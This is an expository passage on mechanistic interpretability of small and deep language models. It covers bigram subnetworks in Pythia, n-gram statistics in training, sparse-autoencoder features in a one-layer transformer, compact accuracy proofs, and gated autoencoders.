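Studying one layer first makes most sense if deeper models contain something similar. A deep model might store short token patterns, much as a one-layer model does, and use its remaining layers to improve on them. Or it might store the same statistics in a form that a one-layer model never has, so methods for reading them from one layer would not work on the deep model. Researchers have searched Pythia's weights for a bigram model, compared deep models' predictions with n-gram statistics (counts of runs of $n$ tokens, starting with single tokens, called unigrams), and tracked both during training.

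### A bigram model inside Pythia

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a small set of weights that acts as a bigram model once all the others are zero. They froze the trained weights and gave each one a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained only the mask $M$, to minimise

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{\text{masked model}}\big) + \lambda\, \frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

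The first term rewards predictions close to the bigram statistics, and the second penalises the share of weights kept. A sigmoid that steepens during training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, so in the end the mask either keeps or deletes each weight. The mask never removes the embedding, unembedding or layer normalisation.

Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisals with those of the bigram statistics, where surprisal is the negative log-probability of the token that came next. The best subnetwork reached a correlation above 0.95 in every model they tried, up to Pythia-1B and GPT-2 large. The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million weights whatever the size of the model, which is a smaller share of the weights in a larger model. For closer study they chose sparser subnetworks. The one in Pythia-160M has 7.2 million weights, or 8.5% of those outside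 the embeddings. The one in Pythia-1B has 1.4 million, or 0.17%, and reaches a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

Deleting the bigram subnetwork and keeping everything else raised the loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger "optimal" subnetwork, selected to preserve the full model's own predictions. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same places had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, a model just repeated one frequent token. In Pythia-1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork also belonged to the optimal one, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance.

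This is good evidence for starting with simple models, since a small part of a deep network is enough for bigram prediction and the rest works badly without it. But the weights in that part may also do other things. Later layers learned to use the output of these weights, so they would probably fail without it even if it served several purposes.

### The first MLP and the direct path

At every checkpoint, the first layer's MLP held the largest share of the Pythia-1B subnetwork. By the end of training, MLPs held 82.1% of it and attention layers 17.9%. Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in GPT-2, which has the standard layout, so it can't be due only to Pythia's parallel layout, in which the first MLP receives only the current token.

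In a model with no layers, the direct path $W_U W_E$ is the bigram table. Chang and Bergen tested whether this also holds in deep models. The accompanying table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals for several altered versions of three models. The subnetworks in it have no size limit.

| What remains of the model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
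| Embedding and unembedding only | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| The same, with a fitted linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Bigram subnetwork in random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |

In Pythia-160M, $W_U W_E$ is a poor bigram table because the first layer has to convert the current token's vector into a form the unembedding can use. Chang and Bergen measured this conversion by fitting a linear map from each layer's activations to the final ones and taking the median angle by which the map rotates them. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced that angle from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The first layer of Pythia-160M's bigram subnetwork also reduced it, from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees.

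As the last row of the table shows, the search found an equally good bigram model among random layer weights, as long as the embeddings were trained. Choosing which of 800 million weights to keep is a powerful way to fit a function, so finding a subnetwork is weak evidence of what training stored in the layers. The deletion results are stronger evidence. Chang and Bergen do not claim that Pythia makes a hidden bigram prediction in its early layers and then revises it.

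On this evidence, gelu-1l is a better model of Pythia's early computation than an attention-only transformer, because gelu-1l's neurons also contribute to bigram predictions. But the resemblance weakens with training. The Pythia-1B subnetwork was most compact at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. When the subnetwork was limited to 500,000 weights, its estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at that point to 0.919 at the end of training, and it spread into more layers and into attention. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the same weights for more nuanced predictions.

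Longer patterns are harder still to locate. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) points out that a standard transformer has to assemble a phrase such as "New York City" implicitly across its layers. Some recent designs, including DeepSeek's Engram, add an explicit n-gram memory to selected layers. This improves language modelling, which suggests that deep models benefit from n-gram tables and that ordinary layers store them inefficiently.

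### Matching predictions to rules

Another approach ignores the weights and asks how often a deep model's prediction could have come from n-gram counts. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Timothy Nguyen built rules from up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps a token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. For the context "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words, another drops "tired" and looks up what follows "the dog", and a third puts a wildcard in its place:

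$$R(t) = \frac{N(\text{the} \,\ast\, \text{dog}\; t)}{N(\text{the} \,\ast\, \text{dog}\; \ast)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of matches in the training text and $t$ is the next token. This gives 378 distinct rules. For every prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top token. He used two models from outside the Pythia family, the 160-million-parameter model for the children's stories in TinyStories and a 1.4-billion-parameter model for Wikipedia.

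| Rules available, up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent run found in training | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any run that ends at the current token | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Also rules that drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Also rules with wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Choosing the rules by a different distance measure raised the last row to 79% and 68%. These figures are high, given that the models' top predictions matched the real next token only 69.6% and 54.9% of the time.

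But the rule is chosen after the model's prediction is known, so a large enough set of rules would always match the model's top prediction. One rule per vocabulary token, each predicting that token with certainty, would be enough. Nguyen therefore also measured the variational distance between the rule's distribution and the model's, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. On TinyStories it fell from 0.466 for the single fixed rule to 0.274 for the full set. The larger set is a better approximation, but it still misplaces more than a quarter of the probability.

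One story contains the words "Roxy loved to climb". In place of "climb", the model predicts "play", and so does the best rule, which matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". This agreement does not show that the model ignored the name "Roxy" or used the full stop, since it could have predicted "play" from the topic of the whole story. Nguyen therefore calls his rules descriptions. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies to a context and why. The fixed rule is the only one in the table whose predictions don't depend on the model's output, and it agrees with the model far less often.

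Nguyen trained models of three sizes on Wikipedia, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As size increased, the models moved further from bigrams but not from n-grams in general. Their average distance to the best rule with at most one token of context rose from 0.737 to 0.768, while the distance to the best rule with up to seven tokens fell slightly, from 0.397 to 0.388.

### What the first updates write into the weights

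A mathematical account of early training gives the strongest reason to expect one-layer and deep models to resemble each other. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed attention-only transformers with several layers that start with weights near zero. Such a model at first gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, $1/|V|$. Gradient descent then changes the output matrix, which maps the stream to logits, by the difference between what occurs in the text and what the model predicts. For a current token $B$ and a next token $C$, the change is proportional to

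$$P(B)\left(P(C \mid B) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

This is a bigram table, though not yet the best one, which would hold $\log P(C \mid B)$. The factor $P(B)$ makes entries larger when $B$ is a common token. Suppose "of" makes up 2% of a text and "the" follows it a quarter of the time, while "Barack" makes up 0.001% and "Obama" follows it 80% of the time. The entry for "of the" is then about 625 times as large as the entry for "Barack Obama", even though "Obama" is much more likely to follow "Barack" than "the" is to follow "of".

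The other weights start to change later. The gradient for a head's value matrix passes through the output matrix, so it is zero until the output matrix has changed. The attention scores affect the output only once the values do. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s\eta$, the value matrices roughly in proportion to $(s\eta)^2$, and the attention weights roughly in proportion to $(s\eta)^4$. The value matrices combine bigram statistics with context statistics, which measure how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish". The attention weights also reflect which tokens are interchangeable, meaning they tend to follow the same words, as "she" and "they" do.

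Im and colleagues proved that these formulas are the same for every layer, but only for a limited number of early training steps, before the layers diverge. At this stage, a deep attention-only model is roughly a stack of layers that have all learned the same associations, so a single layer would be a fair sample of it.

A three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a 3,000-word vocabulary stayed close to the formulas for longer than the proof guarantees. After 100 passes through the data at the higher of two learning rates, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was still above 0.7 for every type of matrix. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35. Nguyen's model reached a loss of about 1.1 on the same stories, though with a different vocabulary, so this test too seems to end early in learning.

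Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and many heads per layer, so Im and colleagues could not compare its weights with the formulas directly. They fed it one token at a time, recorded the activations at each layer, and compared the similarities between tokens with the theory's predictions. Early in training, the activations matched the predictions strongly in every layer, and the attention weights did so in every layer except the first. The match later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Leaving out the MLP's contribution made a clear difference only in the first layer, which is further evidence that the first MLP does something the later ones do not. Heads in layer 13 of 24 specialised sooner than those in layers 2 and 24.

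Because this test feeds in isolated tokens, heads have no earlier tokens to attend to, so it would miss any induction head. The findings support a common starting point for shallow and deep models, but they also show that the layers of a deep model become different from one another.

### Short patterns before long ones

If the first updates store bigrams, longer patterns should come later. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared each model's log-probabilities with n-gram log-probabilities, for $n$ from 1 to 5, on tens of thousands of words in web sentences that were absent from the training data. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer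 n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell most in the larger models.

The same order appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which do not use transformer attention, so it probably comes from next-token prediction rather than from stacked attention layers. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* also reports on the early phase.

In the networks this 2021 paper examines, the identity of the preceding words mattered more than their order at first, but order mattered more later. Attention heads in a one-layer model can supply information about which words came before, since many of them attend to tokens regardless of position.

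Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used a test that separates the stages more sharply. They generated text from n-gram models of Pythia's training data and measured Pythia's loss on it. Bigram text has no patterns longer than two tokens, so a model that uses longer patterns to predict it does worse than one that uses only bigrams. The loss on unigram text reached its low point before the loss on bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256, and both then rose until around step 1,000. The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose, although it levelled off for a while on 3-gram text. The evidence for distinct stages is therefore clearest for unigrams and bigrams.

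After step 1,000, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again, most clearly in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, because Pythia-12B came to predict later positions in a sequence better than earlier ones. On bigram text, in-context learning means estimating from the sequence itself which token follows which, as induction heads can. A deep model can therefore do well on bigram text without using stored bigrams, so a low loss late in training does not prove that the model has kept the bigram statistics it learned early on. Belrose and colleagues base their explanation on a rough match in timing and did not test it by removing the in-context mechanism.

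In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied activations rather than predictions in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained linear probes to read n-gram statistics from the activations, then measured how strongly the gradient of the loss concentrated on the probes' directions, compared with probes trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, this concentration rose from training step 16 for unigram and bigram probabilities. It stayed near zero for a trigram-specific statistic that measures how much more often three tokens occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest. Each probe used a single direction, so the model may still store trigram associations in a more distributed form.

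Simple statistics still account for much of what trained models predict. Michaelov and colleagues fitted each model's log-probabilities with just three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. These explained the most variance early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, and never less than half after the first steps. The fit fell most for the largest Pythia models, in the same phase when they began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

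## The case for testing interpretability methods on one layer

Pythia's early training gives some reason to expect that a one-layer model resembles part of a deep one. Bricken and colleagues had a more practical reason for starting with one layer. They wanted to find out whether sparse autoencoders can extract understandable features from a language model, but they knew of no single number that measures an autoencoder's success. They therefore chose the simplest kind of language model that needs an autoencoder, a one-layer transformer with an MLP. Path expansion is enough for an attention-only model with one layer, but it can't be carried through the neurons of an MLP.

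### Fewer features and cheaper training

Bricken and colleagues argued that a one-layer model makes a good testbed, partly because it probably has fewer features than a large model, so a dictionary of moderate size might cover them all. Small dictionaries also take little compute to train, which helps when a method has many settings to try. The team published the features of 90 dictionaries.

The transformer has about 200,000 weights outside its embedding and unembedding, assuming its heads together are as wide as the model. The main dictionary, with 4,096 features for 512 neurons, has about 4.2 million weights, roughly twenty times as many as the layer it explains. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters.

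A one-layer transformer also takes little enough compute that it can be trained for far longer than usual. The team trained this one on 100 billion tokens, about 500,000 for each of those 200,000 weights, because they hypothesised that such long training leads to cleaner representations in superposition. To train the autoencoders, they ran the model on 40 million texts, sampled 250 positions from each, and used about 8 billion of the resulting activation vectors. Some autoencoder features stopped being active during training. At four points, the team gave these dead features new directions, taken from inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

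A feature in this model also has an almost linear effect on the logits, so a researcher can calculate that effect.

### From a feature to the logits

In the autoencoder's reconstruction of the neuron activations, feature $i$ contributes $f_i\, d_i$, its activation times its direction. The MLP then multiplies the activations by $W_{\text{out}}$, and the unembedding multiplies the result by $W_U$. Both steps are linear, so the feature adds

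$$f_i\; W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

to the logits. The vector $W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary and is the same in every text. Only $f_i$ changes.

Layer normalisation makes this an approximation. Before the unembedding, it subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides them by their standard deviation and multiplies each by a learned constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, so a matrix $\pi$ can represent it. The standard deviation depends on the text, and Bricken and colleagues replaced the scaling with a fixed diagonal matrix $L$. The result is

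$$v_i = W_U\, L\, \pi\, W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

They call the entries of $v_i$ the feature's logit weights.

Suppose a feature has a logit weight of 0.4 for some token. At an activation of 5, it adds 2 to that token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 7.4. At an activation of 10, it adds 4 and multiplies the odds by about 55. A second active feature adds its own amount without changing the first feature's contribution. In a deeper model, later heads and neurons would receive the sum of both features and could respond to the combination.

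The logit weights also provide an independent check, because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations and never uses $W_{\text{out}}$ or $W_U$. If a feature that is active on Arabic text also raises the logits of Arabic tokens, that agreement can't have come from fitting the autoencoder to it.

Features in a single layer can't affect one another while the model computes a prediction, so they can interact only through the text it generates. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature is active on the capitalised words and helps to predict an underscore. Another is active on the underscore and helps to predict the next capitalised word. Bricken and colleagues compare such loops to finite state automata, simple machines that step from one state to the next.

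### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues studied several features in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Weak activations are therefore much less specific, but they also matter less, because a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation.

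The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text. In a few examples, it is inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature is usually active only on the second, and another feature is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlates at 0.74 with a simple statistical score for Arabic script.

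The Arabic feature's logit weights form a large cluster around zero and a small group at the high end, which belongs mainly to Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. High logit weights don't prove that the model uses a feature. The activations might be too small to matter, other components might already have made the affected tokens very unlikely, or the treatment of layer normalisation might be too crude. The team therefore subtracted the feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic text got worse, while predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. When the team prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued with text that matched the feature's interpretation.

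No single neuron matches the Arabic-script feature. Across the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, Arabic script appears only once. The feature's direction has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team trained a second transformer, identical except for its random starting weights, to see whether the feature was specific to one model. The closest feature in the second model had an activation correlation of 0.91 with the original. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

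The logit weights of the two Arabic features are much less correlated, at 0.23. Most of the vocabulary has weights near zero, which appear to be noise left over from superposition. In an extreme case, two features that are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, have an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly raise the logit of the full stop that follows "pone" in citations, and the rest of their weights seem to be interference. Logit weights are easy to calculate, but that doesn't make all of them meaningful.

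### Results for the whole dictionary

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to check, so the case for the method depends more on how typical features behave. They left out 168 dead features and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. One member of the team rated 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The annotator considered weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can look consistent in its strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the annotator couldn't even guess what a typical neuron responded to.

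In a larger test, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from sample texts, then judged which tokens the feature should make more likely. Half of the tokens it judged were among those whose probability the feature raises most, and the rest were random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude did clearly better on features, averaging 74% against 58% for neurons, but about a quarter of its judgements for features were still wrong.

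A readable feature might still account for little of what the layer does. To measure coverage, the team replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the resulting loss with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The main dictionary recovered 79%. The largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

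Bricken and colleagues advise taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point may need more features than the last. Some of the recovered loss may also come from features that nobody can interpret cleanly. In an appendix they call the percentage an overestimate, because a model with its MLP set to zero may be an especially bad baseline. They add that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similar percentages. So a recovery of 79% doesn't mean the dictionary contains 79% of the layer's mechanisms.

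*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or decoder is frozen instead of learned. Freezing either part made the model's loss only modestly worse. When the decoder could move slightly, the autoencoder closely matched and sometimes beat a fully trained one. A good reconstruction can evidently come from directions that training has barely adjusted, so the loss is weak evidence about whether the model itself uses those directions.

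### The control with shuffled weights

To test whether the features simply reflect patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained transformer, then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling kept the distribution of weights in each matrix but destroyed all learned structure.

Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them. The team concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone provides.

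The automated scores are less clear-cut. When Claude used its explanations to predict where each feature would be active, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token features are easy to explain, and the shuffled model had more of them. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. The test on logit effects did distinguish the two models, because the shuffled model's features scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

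*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites this control as a case where automated scores worked well. That is true for logit effects but not for the median score on activations. The paper's similar control on Pythia often showed little difference between trained and random models. The best evidence from the one-layer control therefore comes from the logits, because a feature's effect on them is easy to compute in a model with a single layer.

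### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries contain more features, and many of these are narrower versions of the features in smaller dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their examples is base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features has one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

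Of the three features, one activates mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit feature is much less likely to predict another digit, because the tokenizer would normally have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature puzzled the team until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text encoded in base64. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish such text from other base64 strings.

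Splitting may also explain why small dictionaries contain features for a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These features are surprising because the direct path can already store what usually follows "P", so using neurons for the same job would be redundant. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features that respond to "P" in different contexts, each with its own predictions, and the small dictionary seems to have merged them into one.

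Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", with similar ones close together in activation space. A smaller dictionary would then summarise that set, and choosing the right size would matter less. But they saw features merge as well as split between dictionary sizes, so larger dictionaries do not simply subdivide the features of smaller ones.

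*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) disputes the conjecture. It reports features in larger dictionaries that combine several features from a smaller one, and uses a second autoencoder to break feature directions into parts. If features can combine other features and also be broken down themselves, making the dictionary larger won't necessarily lead to a final list of features.

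Splitting can also remove a useful general feature. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a punctuation feature may split into separate features for full stops, commas and question marks, leaving the larger dictionary with no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept. In a related problem called feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers. The Arabic feature's failure to activate on "al-" fits this pattern.

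These findings weaken one part of the testbed argument. A one-layer model may have fewer features than a deep one, but Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries. They concluded that they probably hadn't found them all, even with 256 features per neuron.

### Nanda's replication on gelu-1l

Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on gelu-1l and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. His autoencoders had 16,384 features for 2,048 neurons, the same ratio as Anthropic's main dictionary. He trained them on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU.

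The reconstruction recovered 92% of the loss, measured against a baseline that sets the MLP's output to zero. Against the same baseline, Nanda found that replacing the layer's output with its average, which is the same for every token and so carries no information about the text, recovered 25%. If the average is used as the baseline instead, the autoencoder recovers $1 - 0.08/0.75$, or about 89%. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, but it would make much more difference to a weaker result.

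About 60% of the features were ultra-rare, meaning active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and seemed to have no interpretation. Of the first eight features outside this group, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines, one for phrases like "and I", and one for the token after "de", "se" or "le". With a sample of only eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 35% to 97%, and Nanda said he had not studied the question rigorously. The replication supports the claim that interpretable features exist in a different one-layer model, but gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

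About 92% of features also had directions spread over many neurons. A single neuron dominated the direction in about 4% of features, and two to ten neurons did in another 4%. This supports using directions instead of neurons as the unit of analysis, but Nanda said he had no idea how to reason about what so many neurons compute together.

The encoder vectors of the ultra-rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction, so the features tended to be active on the same inputs. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. Removing the whole group reduced the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. A second autoencoder with a different random start had almost the same shared direction, so Nanda suspected that the direction reflected something in the transformer. When he trained an autoencoder that was not allowed to use this direction,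 its ultra-rare features shared a different one.

A reader of the post suggested that these features were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless feature to be active less often. Its encoder weights change only when it is active, so it dies more slowly as it activates less. A feature is most likely to stay inactive if its direction puts nearly all activation vectors on the inactive side, so every dying feature would converge on that direction. If training prevents this, the features move to the next best direction.

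Nanda found this persuasive, and it explains why different random starts agree. But the reader also predicted that the features would keep getting rarer, and Nanda had seen them become more common after about 1.6 billion tokens. When he later tried the two-layer model gelu-2l, he found fully dead features but few ultra-rare ones. He had also changed where in the MLP the autoencoder read its input, so the extra layer may not be the cause. In Anthropic's main dictionary, only about 7% of features were ultra-rare, though by a stricter definition. The ultra-rare features that took up more than half of the gelu-1l dictionary may therefore depend on details of the training procedure.

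### Proofs of accuracy

With a single layer, researchers can also test an explanation more strictly by using it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP. Each model was trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 151 models, trained from different random starts, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

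The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The direct path and the position information have almost no effect.

Running the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, proves its accuracy without any explanation of how it works. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues prove that a certain calculation on the weights can never give a figure above the true accuracy, then carry out the calculation. They use the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee, whereas an average over test examples might hide the flaw.

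The first saving comes from the structure of a single attention head. As in the analysis of Shlegeris's four strings, whether a wrong answer beats the right one depends on the sign of a sum with one term per token. Let $s(x)$ be the term for token $x$. Suppose the largest number is $m$, the last is $q$, and the other two are $a$ and $b$. Ignoring the small effect of position, the model is right if, for every wrong answer,

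$$s(m) + s(q) + s(a) + s(b) < 0$$

If the model is right both when the other two numbers are $a$ and when they are $b$, then $s(m) + s(q) + 2s(a) < 0$ and $s(m) + s(q) + 2s(b) < 0$. Averaging these inequalities gives the condition we need, $s(m) + s(q) + s(a) + s(b) < 0$. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers and rely on more of the explanation, but they can easily lose accuracy. For example, suppose one component contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ can be any number from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case of each gives $0 - 63 = -63$. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss with the "mean+diff trick", in which they move the average part of one component into the other before taking the worst case.

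| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

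The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs are fragile, as the last two rows show. The direct path barely affects the models' answers, but a crude bound on the error from simplifying it destroys the guarantee. Guarantees were also tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, so a guarantee's strength is some evidence of how good the explanation is.

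Small errors cause the most trouble when they pass through several matrices. Gross and colleagues lost little by replacing the whole table of attention scores with a simple approximation. When they instead approximated each matrix behind the table separately, they had to assume that all the errors reinforced one another, which made the guarantee trivial. They expect this problem to grow with depth, because there may be no short explanation of why errors in a real network usually don't accumulate. Their models also have no MLP or layer normalisation, so their proofs don't cover even gelu-1l.

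### Attempts to extend the proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend the method to deeper models. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the reconstruction error after layer $l$, the proof uses

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

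where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With $K_l = 2$, no error at the start and a new error of 0.1 in every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and about 410 after twelve.

The paper obtained informative bounds within individual MLP layers but none for a full model. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron, so the other features that act on that neuron contribute to $\delta_l$. In a standard crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. Adding a training penalty raised this to 80% and increased reconstruction loss by 20%, but the bounds for the whole model remained uninformative.

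More limited guarantees are possible for larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that an attention head keeps the same behaviour when its input changes slightly. They examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier research had labelled duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Under a very small change to the embeddings, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only one. These proofs cover attention near particular inputs, not the model's accuracy. Only the first-layer results are fully analytical, because the certificates for deeper layers rely on a sampled estimate of one error term.

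### The drawback of linearity

In a one-layer model, the neurons affect the output only through linear maps, apart from the scaling in layer normalisation. This lets researchers calculate a feature's effect, and it also makes the model more likely to represent features as directions. Sparse autoencoders rely on features being directions, so a one-layer model tests them where this is especially likely to be true. In a deep model, later layers can respond non-linearly to activations, so there is no guarantee that a larger activation always has a larger effect.

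Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the linear structure that made their model easy to analyse might make their results less likely to generalise to models with more layers. They took some confidence from other researchers' work, in which sparse autoencoders had also found interpretable directions in multilayer transformers.

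## Whether feature-finding works as well in Pythia as in one layer

Pythia has many more places to look for features than gelu-1l. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream in each layer. Covering all three takes 3 dictionaries in gelu-1l and 96 in a Pythia model with 32 layers. At Pythia-2.8B's width of 2,560, a dictionary with 131,072 features has about 671 million weights. A full set of 96 would have about 64 billion, roughly 23 times as many as the model itself. In practice, researchers sample a few layers, so their conclusions about Pythia depend partly on which layers they chose.

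The earliest evidence from Pythia slightly predates Anthropic's one-layer study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained autoencoders on small Pythia models, mainly on the residual stream. It used a language model to explain and score the features, which scored higher than neurons and directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis. The method can therefore find readable features in a model with several layers. Determining whether they are as good as those in a one-layer model would require the same measurement on both.

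### One method on three models

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, came closest to such a comparison. They ran the same two kinds of autoencoder on gelu-1l, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. Their aim was to fix shrinkage, a flaw in the ordinary design. The sparsity penalty pushes all activations down, including those of features that really are present. Suppose a single feature should have an activation of 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The autoencoder then minimises

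$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the reconstruction has half the right strength.

A gated autoencoder separates the decision that a feature is active from the estimate of its strength:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gate. Both factors use the same direction for each feature, up to a scale, so the encoder is equivalent to a ReLU with a jump, where the activation stays at zero up to a threshold and then starts from a positive value.

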